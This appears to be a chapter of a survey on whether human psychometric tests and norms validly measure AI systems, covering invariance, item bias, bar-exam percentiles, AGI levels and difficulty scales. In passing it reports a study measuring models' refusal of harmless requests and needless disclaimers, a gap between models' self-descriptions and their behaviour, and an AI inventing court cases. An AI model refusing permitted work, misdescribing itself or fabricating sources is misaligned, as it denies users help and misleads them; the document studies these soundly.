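Most of the direct evidence that invariance fails comes from questionnaires about personality and values. Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 a 60-item questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits 100 times. In a sample of 470 people, the item about being inventive had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, so the trait accounted for 36% of the variation in answers. Across the GPT-4 runs, the loading was 0.25, so the trait accounted for only about 6%.

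Similar average scores would not have shown that the questionnaire worked. Suppose a model answers "agree", or 4 out of 5, to everything. "I am outgoing" then adds 4 points for extraversion, but "I am quiet" is scored in reverse and adds 6 − 4 = 2. The average is 3, close to the human averages of roughly 2.9 to 3.7, even though the model gave every item the same answer. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) cites real models that agreed both that they were introverts and that they were extroverts.

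Invariance can also fail between models. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), several models answered a 44-item personality questionnaire as if they were particular people. When the models were given only those people's demographic details, 17 to 22 of the items had different loadings between the two models in each pair compared.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested whether these questionnaires fail because their traits are human ones. It used 300 new items about things that models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times, and the answers formed five highly reliable factors. But the models' descriptions of themselves had an average correlation of only 0.09 with people's ratings of what the models wrote. The highest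 correlation was 0.40, for verbosity. So a test built specifically for AI, as Sühr and colleagues recommend, also has to be checked against what models do.

These failures apply only partly to ability tests. Questionnaires have no right answers, and developers train models to describe themselves in certain ways, so a model may describe itself as careful without being careful. On an ability test, a model has to demonstrate the ability, for example by solving an equation. The objection about populations applies to both kinds of test, and researchers have begun to check whether it holds for ability questions.

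### Questions that favour people or machines

Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, used a 22-question chemistry test taken by 931 high school students and the 40 quantitative questions of a university entrance exam taken by more than 4,800 people. They ran both tests 20 times on each of six chatbots, an older and a newer one from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. For each question, they used a test-taker's score on the other questions to predict whether the test-taker would answer it correctly. They then checked whether knowing if the test-taker was a human or a chatbot improved the prediction.

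It improved substantially for 10 of the 40 entrance-exam questions, and six of those 10 favoured the chatbots. It also improved for 10 of the 22 chemistry questions, but one of these was a poor question that also produced false positives when the researchers compared students with other students. Of the other nine, four favoured the chatbots and five favoured the students.

Such questions can determine which group scores higher. The chatbots averaged 76% in chemistry and the students 71%. Removing the five questions that favoured students would have widened the chatbots' lead from 5 percentage points to 18, and removing only the four that favoured chatbots would have put the students ahead by 3.

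A second, simpler method gave the opposite direction for all 20 flagged questions, probably because someone swapped its labels. The raw scores support the first method. On question 16, which involves tracking the concentration of a solution through several steps, the chatbots scored 92% and the students 43%. On question 6, which involves interpreting a diagram, the students scored 92% and the chatbots 48%.

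Two chemistry experts concluded that the chatbots did well where a formal rule contradicts a common misconception, and badly on diagrams, subtle wording and long calculations. This is plausible, but the experts knew whether each flagged question favoured chatbots or humans, and they did not examine the unflagged questions for comparison.

Questions that are hard for people are not reliably hard for models. Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, gave 18 models 1,053 multiple-choice questions on reading, history and economics. They compared the share of people who answered each question correctly with the probability that a model assigned to the right answer. The match was closest in English reading for intermediate learners, where correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.56. On some history questions for fourth-grade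 pupils, a related comparison gave negative correlations, meaning that models tended to be more confident about questions that pupils found harder.

The 18 models resembled one another much more than they resembled people. All of them are now old, and the largest had 72 billion parameters, so newer models might give different correlations. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reviews similar work and concludes that models may partly preserve the order of questions from easiest to hardest for people, but misjudge how difficult the questions are. In one case, ten models systematically underestimated the difficulty of 1,031 questions from a national test in Brazil.

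Test questions can change in relative difficulty when they are translated. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) reports that an average of 48% of the tested questions in a set of school mathematics problems functioned differently from their English versions. The figure was 32% for MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. For the flagged questions, the chance of a correct answer typically shifted by about 38 percentage points. An evaluator who has a model's mathematics score in English therefore still has to test the model in Swahili.

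### Right and wrong answers for unintended reasons

Test questions in the training data are the best-known threat to validity. Training on similar questions may raise a model's intercept. If the model has memorised all the answers, its score no longer depends on the ability, so the loading falls to zero.

Statistical checks on the test can miss this. Zeinfeld and colleagues compared test-takers who had the same score on the other questions, so they could detect a single question that was unusually easy for chatbots, but not a whole test that was unusually easy for them. If training had raised the chance of success equally on every question, the chatbots would have looked more able. The newer chatbots may have seen the tests before, as Zeinfeld and colleagues acknowledge, and only new questions could show whether that raised their scores.

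Tools change what a test measures in people too, which is why examiners forbid calculators in mental arithmetic. A model that multiplies two numbers by writing and running a program has shown that it can program. An employer may want to know that, but the fair comparison is then with a person who has a computer. A long context creates a similar problem for memory tests, because a model can look back at what a person would have to remember.

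Failures can be just as misleading. A student sees a printed page, but a chatbot may receive it as an image, a file or a text description, each of which adds its own difficulties. Säuberli and colleagues replaced pictures with written descriptions because their models could not process images, so a low score on those questions might reflect a poor description.

The wording of a test can affect an AI system's score more than the ability being tested. Lin describes a false-belief test, in which the reader knows something that a character does not. GPT-4's accuracy dropped from 97.5% to 0% when an object lay on a box instead of in it. Someone who works out what each character can see should pass both versions. Lin's review also cites differences of up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats that varied only in details such as spacing or punctuation. These results come from older models,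 and current ones may be less sensitive to wording, but an evaluator can easily check by rewording the test.

### Three neuropsychological tests adapted for models

Evaluators can try to control these threats by redesigning a human test. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) redesigns three established tests to form a benchmark called NeuroCognition and tests ten models on it.

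| Test | Task | Ability it measures in people | Main change for models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raven's matrices | Complete a grid by finding its rules | Fluid reasoning | A new version made of text strings |
| Spatial working memory | Find hidden tokens without reopening boxes needlessly | Working memory | A full record of earlier moves |
| Wisconsin Card Sorting Test | Match cards by a hidden rule that changes without warning | Cognitive flexibility | A full record of moves and feedback |

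The score for the box test is the share of tokens found, multiplied by one minus the share of guesses that were avoidable errors. A player who finds all 8 tokens in 40 guesses, with 4 avoidable errors, scores 1 × (1 − 4/40) = 0.90. In the card test, a player completes a rule by making five correct matches in a row. Each completed rule earns 5 divided by the number of guesses it took, so a rule that took eight guesses earns 0.63. The final score is the average over all rules, with uncompleted rules counted as zero.

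Models need the record of earlier moves because they carry nothing over from one call to the next. The researchers tested 11 people with and without this record. On the box test, the record raised the average score from 0.90 to 0.98, and the volunteers blamed most of their errors without it on forgetting, so the version with the record no longer tests people's memory much. On the card test, where players still have to infer the rule, scores rose less, from 0.78 to 0.84.

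Models did better with text than with images on all three tests. On the image version of the box test, scores ranged from 0 to 1.00, and repeated runs could differ widely. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 on the easy version, with a standard deviation of 0.38 over three runs. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 in one setting when the researchers added text to the image.

Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that people struggle to remember the state of the game, while models struggle to manipulate information they already have. A simpler explanation, that GPT-5's main difficulty was probably with vision, fits its result at least as well. The text contained only information that was already in the image, so GPT-5 could evidently manipulate that information once it had read it correctly. Across models, adding text rarely closed the whole gap, so some others may have had both problems.

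The matrices show how adapting a test can alter it. People had averaged 81% on the picture puzzles in an earlier study, but nine volunteers averaged 43 to 44% on the text version. The models, by contrast, did better on the text version. Haznitrama and colleagues argue that both versions measure fluid reasoning because this ability is, by definition, independent of format. But defining the ability this way does not establish that both sets of puzzles measure it. The text puzzles also had rules of their own, such as an even number of vowels, so they were not translations of the pictures.

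The answer format also affected scores, enough to reverse the order of two models. When models chose the missing string from eight options, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 56% and GPT-5 scored 54%. When they had to write the string themselves, Claude Sonnet 4 fell to 39% and GPT-5 rose to 61%.

The researchers also ranked the conditions in the box and card tests by difficulty for people and for each model. Two people's rankings typically correlated at 0.79. Gemini 3 Pro's ranking correlated with the human ranking at 0.79 and GPT-5's at 0.72, but the other eight models' correlations were near zero or negative. This is encouraging for the two strongest systems, though a similar order of difficulty is a weaker property than measurement invariance, and ten models are far too few to test invariance formally.

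### What counts as an individual

Any formal test of invariance requires a population of AI test-takers whose ability varies. In human testing, each person is one test-taker, but an AI test-taker could be a model, a version of a model, a model prompted to play a particular role, or a single run. Sühr and colleagues list what counts as one test-taker as an unsolved problem.

Repeated runs are the easiest data to collect, but they are the hardest to interpret because a model's ability may be the same in every run. If it is, the runs cannot show how strongly a question depends on that ability, just as two good thermometers in a room at constant temperature give uncorrelated readings because only their errors vary. GPT-4's loading of 0.25 on the inventiveness item may therefore result as much from treating runs as individuals as from a failure of the questionnaire. GPT-4 gave the same answer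 every time on 18 of the 60 items, so Sühr and colleagues had to exclude them. They call treating a model as a population "disputable", but did so because nobody has defined a representative sample of models.

Repeated runs also make a sample look larger than it is. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, point to a correction from survey research for observations that come in clusters. If each model provides m runs and the runs of one model correlate at ρ, the effective sample size is

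total runs ÷ (1 + ρ × (m − 1))

Zeinfeld and colleagues collected 20 runs from each of six chatbots. If ρ, the correlation between runs of the same chatbot, were 0.9, the 120 runs would be equivalent to about 6.6 independent test-takers (120 ÷ 18.1). Even if ρ were 0.5, they would be equivalent to only about 11. The large differences on individual chemistry questions are probably real for those six chatbots, but they may not hold for other models.

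Giving one model many different roles makes its answers more varied, but not in the way people's answers vary. In *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026), a model answered 14 questions in the roles of many people. The researchers measured how erratic the answers to each question were, on a scale where 1 is what the Rasch model predicts. Human answers ranged from 0.80 to 1.27, but the model's fell between 0.45 and 0.68 on 12 of the questions. In a given role, the model answered far more predictably than a person with the corresponding trait.

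Separate models are the best match for separate people, since they differ in ability and evaluators usually want to compare them. But many models are closely related, and only a few are among the strongest. Contreras gave each model the same total weight however many times it answered, so the effective sample size was 25 for 240 questionnaire items. A test of invariance between people and the leading AI systems would have an even smaller sample.

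### Claims that survive without invariance

One reply is that none of this matters if evaluators care only about what a system can accomplish, since a model that writes correct proofs is useful however it finds them. Google DeepMind defined its ten faculties on this principle.

The reply holds for criterion-referenced claims. If a model solved 46 of 60 new problems under stated conditions, it did so whether or not the test is invariant. The result is also evidence of how the model would do on similar problems in the same format, but it does not show that the model can do whatever else a person with 46 correct answers can do. That inference relies on how abilities correlate in people. A student who can track concentrations over several steps can usually read a diagram of a solution, but the chatbots in the chemistry study were much better at tracking concentrations than at reading diagrams.

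Some methodologists also think that strict invariance is too much to require, even between groups of people. A test with enough questions will nearly always have a few that work slightly differently for different groups, but their effects on the total score may be small or cancel out. If 3 questions in a test of 30 each give models an unearned advantage of 20 percentage points, the models' total rises by only 2 points, which hardly matters when people and models are 15 points apart. The usual compromise is partial invariance, in which researchers compare the groups on the questions that work the same way for both and adjust for the rest.

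This reply defends comparisons in which the score gap is large and only a few questions have known faults. It helps less when most questions share a fault, as they might if the whole test leaked, because few or no sound questions would be left to anchor the comparison.

Rankings of models can stay stable even when their absolute scores do not. Didenko and colleagues tested the cultural values of 20 models and found that their order stayed broadly stable across roles and topics, while absolute scores shifted by more than 20% of the scale. For the 11 models tested further, the order also held across two languages and two randomness settings. This study measured values rather than ability, but Sühr and colleagues describe a similar pattern in image recognition, where rankings held on newly collected test sets but accuracy figures did not. They add that such rankings are stable only among models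 trained on the same data. People learn from very different experience, so a model's rank relative to people is less likely to hold across tests.

A test score may also predict a model's behaviour even if the model doesn't solve the test the way people do. An evaluator could use Raven's matrices to choose between models without knowing what the puzzles measure in them. But the evidence that the scores predict behaviour has to come from models. A bar exam is a reasonable filter for human lawyers, who rarely invent court cases, so examiners have little reason to test for that. AI systems can fail in this way. Sühr and colleagues cite three lawyers whom a US judge sanctioned for submitting cases that an AI system had made up.

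So far there is little such evidence for adapted human tests, and it is mixed. The average NeuroCognition score correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks across the ten models. The picture version of the matrices correlated at 0.87 with the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, though only six models had results on both. Haznitrama and colleagues paired the other two tests with benchmarks that should require the same ability, but the correlations were 0.43 and 0.24, and either could be due to chance. An evaluator could reasonably use the overall score as a rough guide to a model's general performance, but not yet use the card test to predict how well a model will perform when its instructions change halfway through a job.

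## What does it take to place an AI system at a human percentile?

To state a percentile, an evaluator needs results from people who took the same test and a good reason for comparing the system with those people. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that GPT-4 passed a simulated version of the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers. It scored 298 out of 400, at about the 90th percentile of test-takers, while GPT-3.5 scored 213, at about the 10th. GPT-4's percentile turned out to depend heavily on which test-takers it was compared with.

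### One bar exam score, four ranks

The organisation that writes the exam publishes no percentiles, and OpenAI cited no source for its figure. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) found that the figure fits a chart for the February 2019 bar exam in Illinois, which was similar to the Uniform Bar Exam. But most February candidates are retaking the exam after failing in July (426 of 710 in Illinois in 2021), and repeat candidates score much lower than first-time candidates. The median was about 264 points in February and 282 in July. Martínez therefore also compared GPT-4's 298 points with the scores of other groups.

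| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

GPT-4's answers are the same in every row. The last step shows how a change of group alone can move a rank. Martínez assumed that first-timers' scores follow a normal curve with an average of 287.6. On this curve, about 62% of first-timers score below 298, and about 31% score below 270, the most common pass mark. Once the people who failed drop out, the share below GPT-4 is

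(62 − 31) ÷ (100 − 31) = 45%

The paper's abstract gives 48% instead, which matches its figure for a score of 300. The last two rows are estimates based on the assumed curve, so differences of a few points mean little. The fall from the 90th percentile to near the middle is much too large for that assumption to explain.

Any of the four groups can be a valid comparison, depending on the question. A law school might want to know how GPT-4 compares with July candidates, while a client choosing between GPT-4 and a lawyer should care about the candidates who passed. February candidates are the hardest group to justify, because few people would want to compare a system with a group made up mostly of people who had already failed the exam.

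The score of 298 was also uncertain. The lawyers who graded GPT-4's essays had neither an official marking guide nor training as bar examiners, and their first round of grading was not blind. Martínez replicated the multiple-choice score but found that it depended on the prompt. GPT-4 got 71% of the questions right when simply asked to answer them, and almost 80% when the prompt included worked examples and more context. Those results correspond to the 70th and 95th percentiles among July candidates.

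### Percentiles as levels of AGI

Two frameworks from Google DeepMind specify the comparison group in advance. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) grades AI systems by the share of people they outperform.

| Level | Minimum performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults |
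| Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | Better than every human |

A general system is placed at a level if it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks, and it may do better on some. Morris and colleagues do not propose a benchmark or specify what share of tasks counts as "most", though they expect it to be very high but below 100%. In September 2023, they rated ChatGPT as Emerging overall and as Competent at a few tasks such as short essays and simple coding.

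"Skilled" here means having the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. The same level can therefore set very different standards on different tasks. If 10% of adults can read music, a system that equals the median music reader outperforms 95% of all adults: the 90% who cannot read music and half of those who can. On a task that nearly everyone can do, the median skilled adult is close to the median adult.

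The rule also doesn't define who counts as having a skill. Chess players could include everyone who knows how the pieces move, or only people who have played in a tournament. That choice could change a system's percentile as much as switching from February candidates to qualified lawyers changed GPT-4's.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, DeepMind's 2026 protocol, uses one reference population for all ten of its faculties: a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to a US high school diploma. The protocol requires this education because real work calls for knowledge and abilities that people usually develop by adulthood and through schooling. For each faculty, evaluators combine the task results into one score for every person and system, then report the percentage of people the system outperforms.

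The ten percentiles can be compared with each other if they come from a single population, but they then overstate how well a system does specialised work. GPT-4 would probably have outranked nearly everyone in such a sample at writing about law, but Martínez estimated that its essays were worse than those of 85% of the candidates who passed the bar exam. An evaluator who wants to know whether a system can replace a specialist still needs a sample of specialists.

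### Above the median on all ten faculties

According to the protocol, a system that scores above the human median on all ten faculties is likely to perform well in many real settings. This is a higher standard than average human ability, because very few average people would score above the median on all ten.

Suppose that scores on the ten faculties follow the normal curve and that every pair of faculties correlates at 0.5, which is about the usual figure for human ability tests. On a standard scale, a person's score on faculty i is then

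scoreᵢ = √0.5 × general + √0.5 × ownᵢ

where "general" is a part that all ten scores share and ownᵢ is specific to one faculty. The general part and the ten specific parts are independent of each other and have the same normal distribution.

A person is above the median on faculty i if ownᵢ is greater than −general, and above it on all ten faculties if −general is smaller than all ten ownᵢ values. Since −general has the same distribution as the ownᵢ values, these are 11 draws from one distribution. Each is equally likely to be the smallest, so the chance that −general is the smallest is 1 in 11.

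If the ten faculties were independent, a person's chance of being above the median on all of them would be (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. The chance would be one half only if the faculties were perfectly correlated.

For someone whose general part is exactly average, the chance is also 1 in 1,024, because only the ten independent specific parts decide the outcome. The chance rises to about 18% when the general part is one standard deviation above average. Even among people whose general part is two standard deviations above average, roughly the top 2%, about one in five score below average on at least one of the ten.

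By symmetry, 1 person in 11 is below the median on every faculty, and the other 9 in 11 are above some medians and below others. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* describes a system above all ten medians as matching the cognitive capabilities of at least half the human sample. That is true for each faculty taken alone, but the half consists of different people each time. A system exactly at every median would outperform only 1 person in 11 on every faculty, and 10 in 11 would be better than it at something. So the standard is far higher than "average person", but a system that just meets it still could not do everything that half of all people can do.

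The protocol's highest profile, the 99th percentile on all ten faculties, is even rarer. Under the same assumptions, about 1 person in 100,000 has it. About 7% of people would beat a system with this profile on at least one faculty, so the protocol's description of it as able to match "almost anyone" in the sample is reasonable.

Percentile definitions of AGI will probably pick out systems with a mix of abilities that no person has. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) places AGI at the human median on most cognitive tasks, and predicts that the first system to reach that level will be superhuman on many of them. The system would qualify only once its weakest abilities were good enough, and by then its strongest could be far above the median.

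### What a sound human baseline needs

All these percentiles depend on a human baseline, a set of results from people who did the same tasks. In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) turned advice from measurement theory into a checklist and used it to review 115 published baselines. They concluded that current methods are not rigorous or well documented enough to reliably measure differences between people and models.

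*HumanVQA* (2026), a later audit, found much the same for tests that use images. It examined the reports behind 101 benchmarks in a toolkit for testing vision-language models. Only 49 had a human baseline, and 47 of those gave a score. One gave the screen resolution. Only one other stated a time limit, so for almost all the baselines, a reader cannot tell how long people had to look at a picture.

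Evaluators first have to decide whom to recruit, and then how many people they need. If a system's true position is at a share p of the population, the standard error (the typical error from sampling) of the estimate from n people is

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Near the median, the standard error of a percentile is about 15 points with a sample of 11 people, 5 points with 100 and 1.6 points with 1,000. The 95% margin of error is about twice that. Haznitrama and colleagues had 11 volunteers for two of their three tests, so they could show that the best models reached the typical human range, but a percentile from that sample could be wrong by 30 points.

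Profiles need larger samples than single scores do. Suppose a system's true position is the 55th percentile on all ten faculties. With a sample of 100 people per faculty, it has about an 84% chance of scoring above the sample median on any one of them. If the errors are independent, its chance of doing so on all ten is about 18%. An evaluator could therefore wrongly report a "significant cognitive weakness".

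Percentiles in the upper tail are even harder to estimate. A random sample of 100 people has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of including nobody from the top 1%, and it takes about 300 people to reduce that chance to 5%. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* considers requiring a system to beat everyone in the sample instead, but points out that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. This standard would also become stricter as the sample grew, since the best of 1,000 people is usually better than the best of 100.

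The effort of the people in the human sample matters as much as their number. Bar exam candidates have prepared for months and need to pass, but someone who earns a flat fee for an hour of online puzzles has less reason to try. If 10% of a sample click at random and score below the system, a system at the median of the other 90% will appear at the 55th percentile (10% + 90% × 50%), and one at their 10th percentile will appear at the 19th. Evaluators can reduce this error by paying for correct answers and by adding easy questions to identify people who are not reading.

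People and systems should also be tested under the same conditions. DeepMind's protocol calls for the same instructions, examples, answer format and tools for both. This is hard to achieve. For example, people take the bar exam without books, but Martínez argues that GPT-4's training on a huge body of text effectively made the exam open-book for the model.

ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games from the organisation ARC Prize, shows how much a model's score can depend on its harness, the software that connects it to the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with one that also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests. The second condition is arguably closer to that of people, who do not lose their train of thought between moves, but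 only the first is the same for every company's models.

Even with the same players, someone has to choose which of them will represent people. ARC-AGI-3 compares the number of actions a system needs with the number a human needed. According to The Decoder, the human standard was originally the second-best of ten first-time players, and the scoring squared the ratio of human actions to system actions. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* announced a change to the median player on each level, so that one unusually efficient run would no longer set the standard. If the second-best player needed 40 actions on a level and the median player needed 60, a system that needed 60 would score (40 ÷ 60)² = 44% by the first standard and 100% by the second.

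Finally, the percentile should be reported with its uncertainty. Besides the sample of people, the protocol lists three sources of uncertainty: poor tasks, tasks that do not isolate the faculty, and randomness in the system's answers. This randomness can be large. In Haznitrama and colleagues' harder picture version of the box test, Gemini 3 Pro averaged 0.79 with a standard deviation of 0.24 over three runs, so its rank could change considerably between runs.

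*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, lists what developers should report about a human baseline: how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they had, and any differences between the human test and the AI test. A developer with no human baseline should explain why and offer another point of reference. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three leading companies' reports from spring 2025 with this standard and found noticeable differences.

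### Clinical intelligence tests given to models

Publishers of clinical intelligence tests already do much of this for people. They recruit large national samples and have trained examiners follow a fixed script. The Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale (WAIS) is the most widely used of these tests, so its human norms are among the best available to AI evaluators.

Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026), in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, gave 11 parts of its fourth edition to six models, all now old. They converted the questions into text or images, and clinical psychologists scored the answers. They left out the parts that require drawing or handling objects, so there is no score for processing speed. The scores below are on the IQ scale, where 100 is average.

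| Model | Verbal comprehension | Working memory | Perceptual reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 136 | 150 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 141 | 150 | 58 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 114 | 139 | 50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 141 | 145 | 50 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 138 | 150 | 52 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 145 | 145 | 81 |

Most of the verbal and memory scores are at or above the 99th percentile. All the perceptual scores are below the 1st, except Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, which is at the 10th. GPT-4 Turbo's working memory and perceptual reasoning scores differ by 100 points. If these two scores correlate at 0.5 in people, their difference has a standard deviation of 15 points, so GPT-4 Turbo's gap is 6.7 standard deviations. If the differences are normally distributed, far fewer than one person in a billion would have a gap that large.

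A single IQ score would hide how widely GPT-4 Turbo's abilities vary. The simple average of its three scores is 112, about the 79th percentile. A psychologist could expect a person with an IQ of 112 to do fairly well on most mental tasks, but GPT-4 Turbo's average combines two abilities at or near the top of the human range with one at the very bottom.

The percentiles are also less exact than they look because many scores are at the limits of the scale. Three models got the highest possible working memory score, 150. Every model got the top score for repeating digits, where the longest sequence has only nine digits. The models could probably have repeated much longer sequences, but the test can't measure this.

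Galatzer-Levy and colleagues therefore built a harder set of tests, the AIQ Benchmark, which has 428 questions in nine parts and digit sequences of up to 1,600 items. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on seven of the parts for three Gemini models, from the oldest tested to the newest.

| Task | 1.5 Flash | 2.5 Pro | 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defining rare words | 96 | 98 | 99 |
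| Recognising a digit sequence | 67 | 100 | 100 |
| Reversing a digit sequence | 39 | 89 | 100 |
| Balancing scales, described in words | 46 | 90 | 97 |
| Balancing scales, shown in pictures | 31 | 69 | 97 |
| Completing a visual pattern | 29 | 62 | 80 |
| Finding what is missing from a picture | 53 | 63 | 80 |

The paper concludes that verbal reasoning matured faster than visual reasoning and that perceptual organisation, the skill behind the last task, "remained largely stagnant". The first conclusion fits the older models, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did equally well on both versions of the scales. The second is hard to reconcile with a rise from 53% to 80%. With only 49 questions, the margin of error is wide, but not wide enough to account for that rise. A perceptual IQ of 50 describes models from 2024 and is now out of date.

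The new benchmark also drops human percentiles and compares models with Gemini 1.5 Flash instead. Gemini 3.1 Pro's odds of a correct answer were about 52 times as high, so on a question that Gemini 1.5 Flash had an even chance of answering correctly, Gemini 3.1 Pro would have a 98% chance. This comparison helps track progress between models but does not rank them among people. The memory tests soon became too easy, even with sequences far beyond human memory, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got full marks on all four. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues expect to need new questions and norms regularly.

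### Systems above the best person sampled

A longer test removes the ceiling caused by running out of hard questions, but percentiles have another ceiling that remains at any test length. Once a system outperforms everyone in the sample, its percentile cannot rise, so a system slightly better than the best person gets the same rank as one a thousand times better. Percentiles can also stop below 100 when many people share the top mark. GPT-4 earned the highest possible grade in Advanced Placement Biology, but OpenAI put it at the 85th percentile because 15% of candidates got that grade.

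Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from near the bottom of the scale to near the top within months. When the benchmark launched in 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. By September, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels, and R&D World reports that it averaged 51.7% fewer moves per level. Changing the human standard, as in the example above, would have raised a score of 0.5% only to about 1.1%, so it cannot explain this rise.

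Astra scored 99.9%, so a successor that finished every game in half as many moves would gain at most a tenth of a percentage point. Move counts would still distinguish the two systems because they aren't capped at human performance. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which reviews the claims that followed Astra's release, notes that ARC Prize also warns against treating a near-perfect score as proof of AGI.

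Tasks that nobody has solved pose a different problem, because everyone in the sample scores zero. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. According to OpenAI, an internal model generated the proof, and GPT-6 Astra formalised and verified it. The first system to solve such a problem outperforms 100% of mathematicians on it, but only in the trivial sense that none of them had solved it. The percentile does not reflect how hard the problem was or what else the system can solve.

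A system can outperform 100% of humans with a modest ability. Morris and colleagues include communication with animals among the skills that a superhuman system might have, because people cannot do it. A program that correctly interpreted a single dolphin whistle would therefore outperform 100% of humans, and so would the first system to solve the Navier–Stokes problem. To tell the two achievements apart, an evaluator has to describe what each system did and how difficult it was.

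The Navier–Stokes case also shows why evaluators need to say which system a profile belongs to. As AGI Society points out, GPT-6 Astra does not necessarily have an ability that several systems show collectively. An evaluator who credited Astra with finding the proof as well as formalising and verifying it would mix the profiles of two models.

Recruiting stronger performers can raise the ceiling for a while. But if evaluators added champions and leading researchers to a general sample, it would no longer represent the population, and everyone else's percentiles would be too low unless the evaluators reweighted the sample. It is cleaner to keep the representative sample for percentiles and report the experts' results separately.

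### Norms that age as people work with AI

Human norms go out of date even without AI, as the large gains on some reasoning tests during the twentieth century showed. People's use of AI also makes norms outdated, in ways that can either raise or lower a system's rank.

An AI system's percentile depends on whether the people it is compared with use AI tools. Suppose a system is at the 80th percentile of unaided people, and AI tools raise everyone's performance on the task by one standard deviation. Among people who use the tools, the same system is only at the 44th percentile. Morris and colleagues ask whether the comparison group should have such tools, and leave the answer to depend on the task. Their example is a self-driving car. If most drivers already have automatic braking and lane warnings, comparing the car with someone driving without such help would be a poor way to judge whether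 it makes the road safer.

Reliance on AI might also weaken what people can do alone, a risk that Morris and colleagues list even for AI used as a simple tool. If unaided performance fell by half a standard deviation, a system at the 80th percentile would rise to the 91st when compared with a new sample of people, even though the system had not improved.

Evidence on this second effect is limited. *Efficiency Without Cognitive Change* (2025) gave people four parts of an older Wechsler test before and after a period of working with AI, and reported greater efficiency but no change in the abilities tested. Because the participants already had their skills, the experiment cannot show what happens to people who learn to write or program with AI from the start. Those people will affect the norms only when they are old enough to be included in the norming samples.

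Undetected AI use can also distort the human baseline, because participants who take a test online at home can paste the questions into a chatbot. If 30% of them do so and score at least as well as the system under test, a system that outperforms 90% of unaided people will appear to outperform only 63% (70% × 90%). Supervised testing prevents this, but it costs more and makes large samples harder to recruit.

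Evaluators can keep percentiles comparable over time by using a fixed reference group, such as unaided adults tested in 2026, much as economists state prices in the dollars of a single year. A rise in percentile would then reflect a change in the system. But the fixed group would gradually stop resembling the people an employer could hire, so evaluators would also need a current sample of people working with their usual tools.

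## Can scales of task difficulty replace human factors and norms?

A high jumper's result is a height in centimetres, which doesn't depend on who else is jumping. Evaluators can try to measure an AI system in a similar way, by rating how much of each ability a task demands and finding the level at which the system starts to fail. This would avoid a problem with norms, which is that a percentile stops rising at the best person in the sample. It would also avoid a problem with factors, which change with the models and benchmarks that an analyst includes. But the scale is hard to build, because reasoning has no natural unit like the centimetre.

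*General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) presents the most detailed set of such scales so far. Its method, ADeLe (from "annotated demand levels"), rates every test question on 18 scales. Level 0 means that the question requires none of the ability, and level 5, the highest, covers very high demands and anything beyond them.

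### One question on 18 scales

| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| Abilities (11) | Attention and scanning, verbal comprehension, verbal expression, abstraction, identifying relevant information, critical thinking, knowing what one knows, modelling other minds, logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, spatial and physical reasoning |
| Knowledge (5) | Applied sciences, everyday life, formal sciences, natural sciences, social sciences and humanities |
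| Other sources of difficulty (2) | Atypicality (how unlikely it is that the task has appeared elsewhere), volume (how long a competent person needs) |

The list includes atypicality and volume because a question can be easy or hard for reasons unrelated to the ability it tests. A model may have memorized a common question. An exercise with ten additions gives more chances for a mistake than a single addition, although the arithmetic is no harder. Zhou and colleagues also record the chance that a guess will fail, which is 75% for a multiple-choice question with four options.

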